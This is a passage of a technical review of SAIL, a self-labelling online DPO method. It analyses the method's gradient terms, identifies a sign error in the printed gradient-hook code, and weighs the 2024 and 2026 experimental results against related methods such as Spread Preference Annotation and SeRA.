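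A more mundane possibility is that $T_3$ mainly stretches margins. DPO with a smaller $\beta$ might then have much the same effect, because doubling every implicit reward moves the policy exactly as far as halving $\beta$ for the original rewards.

### The three variants

SAIL has three variants. The letters in each name give the sources of the prompt, the responses and the preference label, in that order, where D stands for dataset, P for policy and R for reward model. All three variants take their prompts from the dataset and keep the ordinary DPO gradient, $T_2$.

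| Variant | Responses | Labels | Gradient terms | Extra work | Extra training time over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Dataset | Policy | $T_2 + T_3$ | Relabelling | 12% |
| DPP | Policy | Policy | $T_1 + T_2 + T_3$ | Generation | 86% |
| DPR | Policy | Reward model | $T_1 + T_2$ | Generation and reward scoring | 189% |

The times are for Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the experiments, at each variant's best settings. The mixture weight was 0.4 for DDP and 0.3 for DPP and DPR, and the coefficient on the added gradient was 0.2 for DDP and DPP and 0.3 for DPR. So even in DPP and DPR, about 70% of the examples were ordinary dataset pairs. Ding and colleagues kept the share of generated examples at or below 0.3 to limit the extra time.

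The gradient terms each method needs depend on where its responses and labels come from. $T_1$ accounts for the policy's influence on which responses appear. DDP generates no responses, so it doesn't need $T_1$ and isn't online training in the usual sense. $T_3$ accounts for the policy's influence on labels, so DPR, whose labels don't come from the policy, doesn't need it.

DPR uses outside reward models, rather than the policy, to label its data. These models come from the creators of the two datasets and have about 7 billion parameters, fourteen times as many as Qwen1.5-0.5B, so a small policy trained with DPR is partly learning from a larger model. The reward models agree with the datasets' own labels 78.1% of the time on helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF and 81.6% of the time on overall quality in UltraFeedback. Agrawal comes closest to this variant in his GPT-2 experiments, where separate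 classifiers, rather than the policy, score sentiment or toxicity.

### DDP in numbers

DDP is the easiest variant to follow because the appendix prints its relabelling code. For each dataset pair selected for relabelling, the code computes the policy's probability p that the dataset's chosen response is better, then swaps the two responses with probability 1 − p. The original human label affects the outcome only through what the policy has already learned.

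At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so DDP has a 50% chance of swapping each pair it relabels. With a mixture weight of 0.4, it flips about 20% of the dataset's labels. This share falls as the model learns. Once the chosen response's implicit reward is two points higher than the rejected one's on a typical pair, DDP flips only 12% of the relabelled pairs, or about 5% of all pairs.

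This resembles label smoothing, an option in TRL, the library on which SAIL's code builds. TRL's guide, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, describes label smoothing as a conservative version of DPO that assumes a fixed share of labels is wrong. Setting that share to 20% gives the same average gradient as DDP's flips at the start of training. With this setting, label smoothing stops widening a pair's margin when the model gives the dataset's choice a probability of 80%, but DDP has no such stopping point because its flips become rarer as that probability rises.

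The coefficient on $T_3$ changes how strongly each relabelled pair pulls. Let $u$ now stand for the pair's DPO loss, $-F$. The code's loss for that pair is $u - 0.1u^2$ at a coefficient of 0.2, and its gradient is

$$(1 - 0.2u)\,\nabla u$$

If the new label favours the response the model scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31 and the pair keeps 94% of its ordinary gradient. If it favours a response the model scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the pair keeps 57%. At a loss of 5 the gradient is zero, and above that it reverses, so training moves the model away from the label it has just drawn. The reversal is rare because, when the scores are five points apart, the model draws the label favouring the lower-scored response less than 1% of the time.

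The scaling explains how $T_3$ strengthens the model's existing preferences. Without it, at a margin of one point, the agreeing and disagreeing labels each contribute 0.197, in opposite directions. With the coefficient at 0.2, they contribute 0.184 and 0.145. The disagreeing label's contribution shrinks more, which leaves a net push of 0.039 toward the model's existing preference order.

Averaged over the random labels, DDP at these settings is therefore ordinary DPO at 60% strength plus 0.08 times the gradient of negative entropy. The 60% matters little in practice because AdamW, TRL's default optimizer, largely cancels overall scaling of the gradient. The entropy term changes where training ends up. If annotators split 75 to 25 on a pair, DPO settles at 75% for the majority's choice, while DDP settles at about 78%. With the exact gradient, which has a coefficient of 1, DDP would settle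 at about 89%. DDP overstates annotators' agreement by design, which fits its large gain in reward margin, the gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses.

### The printed code for $T_1$

The code for $T_3$ matches its formula, but the code for $T_1$, which DPP and DPR both use, doesn't. Ding and colleagues add $T_1$ with a gradient hook, a function that changes the gradient during backpropagation. The hook acts on the log-probabilities of the two responses, $\log\pi_w$ and $\log\pi_l$.

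Training minimizes a loss, so equation 10, with its misprint corrected, calls for adding $-cF$ to the loss gradient for each response, where $c$ is the coefficient. The printed hook instead adds

$$-\,\frac{c\,F}{\log \pi_w} \quad\text{for the chosen response and}\quad -\,\frac{c\,F}{\log \pi_l} \quad\text{for the rejected one}$$

A response's log-probability is negative, often with a magnitude in the hundreds, so dividing the term by it reverses the term's sign and makes its magnitude far smaller. For a pair with $F = -0.693$, as at the start of training, and a log-probability of $-200$ for both responses, setting $c = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ gives the following entries in the loss gradient.

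| Term | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO gradient ($T_2$) | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| $T_1$ from the formula | +0.139 | +0.139 |
| $T_1$ from the printed code | −0.0007 | −0.0007 |

A positive entry lowers a response's probability and a negative one raises it. For this pair, the formula's $T_1$ is almost three times the size of the DPO gradient, and the printed code's $T_1$ is about 1.4% of that gradient's size.

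The change of sign defeats the purpose of $T_1$, which Ding and colleagues meant to encourage varied responses. $F$ and the log-probability are always negative, so the printed hook raises the probability of every generated response, but least for the pairs that the formula favours most. It also pushes a response with log-probability $-50$ four times as hard as one with $-200$. Early in training, while $F$ is the same for all pairs, this difference nudges the policy toward short and predictable responses.

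The code is still wrong under TRL's conventions. Hugging Face's guide to version 0.9.4, from around the time of the SAIL preprint, specifies that DPO sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. If the code averaged them instead, the divisor would be nearer to $-1$ and the term would have roughly the right size, but still the wrong sign. The division appears four times, for both responses in both variants, so a slip in one line doesn't explain it. The most likely source is the identity $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, which requires dividing by the probability if the hook acts on the probability itself, but no division if the hook acts on its logarithm.

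A second, smaller discrepancy comes from averaging. DPO code usually averages the loss over a batch, as does the version in the model library of Cerebras, an AI chip maker. The gradient that reaches the hook has therefore already been divided by the batch size, but the term the hook adds has not. With eight pairs per batch, TRL's default, the DPO entries in the table shrink to 0.006 in size, and the printed $T_1$ goes from 1.4% to 11% of their size. It is still 25 times smaller than in a correct implementation and has the wrong sign.

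The appendix presents these excerpts as demonstration code, so the code that produced the experimental results may differ. TRL offers no later version to compare them with. The August 2026 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists fifteen types of loss, but not SAIL or "generalized_sigmoid", the printed code's name for its loss. Agrawal built his own version on TRL but doesn't print its code. The reported behaviour also doesn't show whether the experiments used the printed code. Ding and colleagues found that DPP could become unstable at coefficients above 0.4, which a full-sized $T_1$ might explain. But in DPP the same coefficient also multiplies $T_3$, and at 0.4 that term already reverses the gradient for any pair with a loss above 2.5.

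If the experiments used the hook as printed, DPR was close to plain DPO on a mixture of dataset pairs and fresh pairs that a reward model labelled. Any advantage over offline DPO would then come from the fresh responses and the reward model, with little or no contribution from the term that distinguishes SAIL from earlier online methods.

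## What the experiments measured

### The 2024 tests on a small model

The evidence that SAIL works in practice comes mainly from tests that Ding and colleagues ran in 2024. They began with Qwen1.5-0.5B, which is small enough for many training runs, and then applied the best settings to two larger models. All three models date from the first half of 2024, so the results show how SAIL compared with DPO at that time.

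The small model trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the main results use the helpfulness labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the one the dataset marks as chosen. Ding and colleagues also recorded the average score from a reward model and the reward margin on unseen pairs. The table shows each variant's best result as a change from DPO.

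| Variant | Win rate (points) | Reward-model score | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | +3.9 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| DPP | +11.6 | +3.6 | +0.03 |
| DPR | +11.4 | +6.3 | +0.03 |

DPR's lead in reward-model score is partly circular, because the same reward model labels its training pairs. GPT-4, which was not used in training, rated DPR and DPP about equally. DDP's large gain in reward margin is weak evidence of better responses, because its added gradient term is designed to widen margins. Ding and colleagues suspect that DDP overfits to responses like those in the dataset.

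These are the best results from a sweep over two settings that DPO doesn't have, and picking the best of many noisy runs exaggerates the gain. The size of the exaggeration is uncertain because the paper reports no repeated seeds, error bars or number of judged prompts. With 500 prompts, for example, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The best of ten equally good runs would come out about 3.4 points too high on average, if their errors were independent. That is nearly all of DDP's gain but less than a third of DPP's or DPR's.

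### The larger models

For the second stage, Ding and colleagues trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 graded each response on its own, from 1 to 10. The trained model won only if its grade was higher than the grade of the dataset's chosen response, so a tie counted as a loss. They also ran MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions, with answers graded out of 10 by GPT-4 Turbo.

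| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | Before preference training | 31.3% | 1508 | 8.26 |
| | DPO | 34.2% | 1637 | 8.44 |
| | DDP | 40.9% | 1473 | 8.15 |
| | DPP | 46.7% | 2090 | 8.55 |
| | DPR | 42.3% | 2495 | 8.37 |
| Llama-3 | Before preference training | 34.0% | 1434 | 8.10 |
| | DPO | 39.1% | 1685 | 8.05 |
| | DDP | 36.4% | 1675 | 8.08 |
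| | DPP | 50.4% | 2051 | 8.33 |
| | DPR | 47.2% | 2587 | 8.61 |

DPP has the best win rate on both models, 12.5 points above DPO on Phi-3 and 11.3 on Llama-3. The settings were tuned on a different model and dataset, so the sweep can't have inflated these gains as it may have inflated the first set. DPP also never trains on the reward model's scores, so its improvement on them is more credible than DPR's. The reward model ranks DPR above DPP on both Phi-3 and Llama-3, while GPT-4 ranks them in the opposite order.

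The results for DDP are less convincing. On Llama-3, its win rate is 2.7 points below DPO's, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that all three variants outperform DPO on this measure.

On MT-Bench, DPP beats DPO on both models, by 0.11 and 0.28. DPR has the highest score on Llama-3 but falls slightly below DPO on Phi-3. Every form of preference training lowered Phi-3's second-turn score, from 8.51 to 8.16 with DPO and 7.93 with DPP. If the grades of individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 160 answers has a standard error of about 0.16, so most of these differences are too small to interpret.

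### The missing comparisons

The SAIL abstract claims significant improvements over "state-of-the-art iterative RLHF methods", but the experiments don't include any of those methods. DPO is the only other training method in the tables. Ding and colleagues say they didn't focus on iterative DPO and PPO because they require a lot of computation. This is a weak reason for omitting iterative DPO, since SAIL's own DPR variant takes nearly three times as long as ordinary DPO.

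A method's measured lead can depend heavily on the baseline. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) tested a related self-labelling method against ordinary DPO and a version of DPO that trains in several rounds. Claude 3 judged each model's responses against those of the SFT model. With TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the win rates were 59.8% for DPO, 64.4% for DPO in rounds and 73.1% for SeRA. With Pythia-2.8B, they were 57.5%, 65.9% and 71.7%. Using DPO in rounds as the baseline instead of ordinary DPO removes about a third of SeRA's lead with TinyLlama and well over half with Pythia.

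SAIL also changes the training data and the gradient at the same time. Separating their effects requires a run with the same mixture of dataset pairs and new pairs but with the coefficient on the added gradient set to zero. Ding and colleagues swept this coefficient, but their tables and discussion of the sweep include no result at zero. They do report that DPR generally improved as the share of new data grew, which suggests that the data matter. Lanchantin and colleagues' large gains from plain online DPO also show that fresh responses can help a lot without an extra gradient term. The 2024 results therefore support DPP and DPR as complete recipes but don't show that the added gradient is responsible for the gains.

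### Agrawal's tests on GPT-2

Agrawal's master's paper comes closest to the missing comparison. His GPT-2 model generated two responses to each prompt, an oracle scored them, and the model trained on the scored pairs before generating the next batch. He describes his DPO baseline as also generating two responses per prompt. If it did so in every round, the two methods differed only in $T_1$.

SAIL was tested on three tasks. The first was to write positive film reviews, which a sentiment classifier scored. GPT-2 learned this too easily, so the task was made harder by building the initial pairs from the output of a model trained to write negative reviews. The second was to continue prompts without toxic language, again with a classifier as the oracle. The third was to answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, where the oracle was the F1 score, a measure of word overlap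 with the reference answer.

Agrawal concludes that SAIL consistently outperformed DPO in sentiment generation and question answering. This comparison is the most direct evidence that $T_1$ helps, but he presents the results as learning curves, without a table of scores or any measure of variation between runs. The weight on $T_1$ also needed tuning, to about 0.3 for sentiment and 0.1 for question answering. Each oracle served as both the training signal and the final measure, so the tests show that SAIL raised the score it was training on, but not that people would prefer its outputs. None of the tasks used labels that the model made itself.

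### The 2026 retest

Wu and colleagues compared DPO, SAIL and their penalized version of SAIL on the same three language models and two datasets. They report wins, ties and the average difference between GPT-4's grades for the model's response and the dataset's chosen response. The column that counts each tie as half a win is calculated from their figures.

| Test | Method | Wins | Ties | Wins plus half of ties | Grade difference |
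|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen1.5-0.5B | DPO | 26% | 14% | 33% | −2.21 |
| | SAIL | 29% | 0% | 29% | −2.00 |
| | SAIL with penalty | 43% | 6% | 46% | −0.89 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen1.5-0.5B | DPO | 0% | 7% | 3.5% | −2.58 |
| | SAIL | 1% | 8% | 5% | −2.11 |
| | SAIL with penalty | 3% | 18% | 12% | −1.30 |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 | DPO | 11% | 15% | 18.5% | −1.16 |
| | SAIL | 15% | 60% | 45% | −0.15 |
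| | SAIL with penalty | 30% | 40% | 50% | −0.30 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3 | DPO | 22% | 24% | 34% | −0.93 |
| | SAIL | 23% | 29% | 37.5% | −0.70 |
| | SAIL with penalty | 34% | 29% | 48.5% | −0.23 |

SAIL's leads over DPO in win rate are 3, 1, 4 and 1 points, far smaller than those of DPP and DPR in 2024. The paper doesn't state how many prompts GPT-4 judged, but it was probably about 100 per test, because every win and tie rate is a whole percentage and all the UltraFeedback grade differences are multiples of 0.01, although the paper prints them to three decimals.

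With 100 prompts, a 3-point gap between 26% and 29% has a standard error of about 6 points. Averaged over the three tests in which DPO won any comparisons, SAIL's lead is 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.3. DPR's corresponding leads in 2024 averaged 9.2 points. So the retest doesn't establish that SAIL beats DPO on win rate, and it casts some doubt on the size of the earlier gains. It can't rule them out, particularly since DPO also scored much lower than in 2024, which suggests that the set-ups differed in other ways.

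Win rates also don't distinguish ties from losses. On Phi-3, DPO lost 74% of its comparisons and SAIL lost only 25%, because 60% of SAIL's were ties. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, SAIL falls behind DPO if ties count as half a win. Average grades were higher for SAIL in all four tests, and the gap was much larger on Phi-3 than elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues don't say which variant of SAIL these figures describe. They used the datasets' reward models in training, which suggests DPR. But their printed algorithm omits $T_1$, and if the experiments followed that algorithm, the SAIL rows show results for plain online DPO with a reward model as labeller.

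In their July 2026 paper on ranked lists, Wu and colleagues also ran a version of SAIL on the newer Qwen3 models, using pairs and reward-model labels. The reward model preferred the trained model's response to the SFT model's on 61.7% of prompts for Qwen3-0.6B and 67.2% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-4's judgments showed much less improvement. The share of prompts on which it preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one rose from 5.9% to 7.8% for the smaller model and from 24.6% to 25.0% for the larger. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, which would make the larger model's gain a single prompt. The gap between the two judges is further reason to discount improvements measured by the reward model that supplied the training labels.

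### Results with the reverse-KL penalty

In the retest by Wu and colleagues, the reverse-KL penalty made a bigger difference than SAIL did. Adding it to SAIL raised the win rate by 14 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, and by 2, 15 and 11 points on UltraFeedback. If there were 100 prompts per test, the gains of 14 and 15 points are more than two standard errors. On Phi-3, however, the penalty turned ties into both wins and losses, and the average grade fell slightly.

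Two more comparisons would help to explain the improvement. Testing DPO with the same penalty would show whether the penalty helps without SAIL. Testing the model before preference training would show whether the penalty improved the model or only kept training from making it worse. A penalty that holds a policy near its starting point can raise the win rate by preventing such damage. In the 2024 tests, Llama-3 won 34.0% of comparisons before any preference training. In the retest, it won 22% after DPO, 23% after SAIL and 34% after SAIL with the penalty. The set-ups differed, so this comparison is loose, but the penalty may have done little more than preserve the model's original performance.

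Another set of UltraFeedback tests trained only the last layer, to match the assumptions of the convergence theorems more closely. The win rates for DPO, SAIL and the best of three penalized versions, which differed in penalty strength, were 1%, 1% and 4% for Qwen, 13%, 16% and 23% for Phi-3, and 0%, 5% and 13% for Llama-3. On Phi-3, the penalized version also had the highest loss rate, at 43%, against 40% for SAIL and 37% for DPO. The improvement was clearest on Llama-3, where the loss rate fell from 93% with DPO to 69% with SAIL and 59% with the penalized version.

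Wu and colleagues also tested the penalized method on four simulated robot-control tasks: opening a door, walking, standing and running. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two methods' average rewards divided by the variation between runs. The penalized version's advantage was 0.43, 0.87, 0.09 and 0.46 over plain SAIL on the four tasks, and between 0.35 and 0.58 over PEBBLE, an earlier preference-based method. These are mostly small to medium effects. Even the largest would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only with about 12 or more runs per method, and they report using multiple seeds but not how many.

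### Does SAIL need fewer human labels?

DDP and DPP collect no new labels after the initial dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, online training in which people judge every new pair would require about 15,000 extra judgements, assuming five passes through 10,000 pairs with 30% new examples.

But that saving is relative to a method Ding and colleagues didn't test. Their DPO baseline uses the same initial labels as SAIL and no others. To show that SAIL gets more from each label, they would have to train it on part of the dataset and compare it with DPO trained on all of it, but no experiment varies the number of labels. DPR also relies on uncounted preference data, which was used to train its reward model. The UltraFeedback tests can't measure savings in human labels because GPT-4 produced the dataset's preference scores.

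A closely related method offers better evidence. In *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on a small labelled part of UltraFeedback. The model then generated two responses to each new prompt, labelled the one with the higher implicit reward as the winner, and trained on the labelled pairs. The researchers repeated this for several rounds and measured win rates against GPT-4 on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives the win rates after two rounds, with the benchmark's correction for response length.

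| Share of labels used | Approximate number of pairs | DPO | Spread Preference Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% |

With about 1,000 labelled pairs, the self-labelling method did better than DPO with 6,000. After three rounds from 2,000 pairs, it also outperformed Zephyr-7B, which has the same base model and was trained on all the labels, by 15.4% to 11.8% after correcting for answer length. Without that correction its lead was much larger, 21.1% to 10.0%, so part of the apparent gain came from longer answers. Adding labels beyond the first thousand pairs still helped at every step, which suggests that self-labelling gets more out of the original preferences but doesn't replace them.

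This makes it plausible that SAIL could save labels too. But Spread Preference Annotation always labels the response with the higher implicit reward as the winner, so every new pair reinforces the model's existing ranking. SAIL draws its labels at random, so they reinforce that ranking much less. DICE, a 2025 method by Chen, Liu and colleagues, also labels new responses with implicit rewards. Kim and colleagues describe it as similar to their own method but focused on controlling length.

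SeRA's mixture of data is closer to SAIL's. Ko and colleagues first train on the full labelled dataset. In later rounds they keep the 70% of labelled pairs with the largest implicit reward margins and add self-labelled pairs equal to 30% of the dataset, about the same share of new examples as in DPP. SeRA starts with all the labels, so its main results don't test label savings either, but they do compare training with and without the self-labelled pairs. On TinyLlama, selecting the labelled pairs raised the win rate on HH-RLHF from 63.0% for DPO in rounds to 65.4%, and adding the self-labelled pairs raised it to 66.1%. On TL;DR, a summarization dataset, the corresponding figures were 59.6%, 61.0% and 62.7%.
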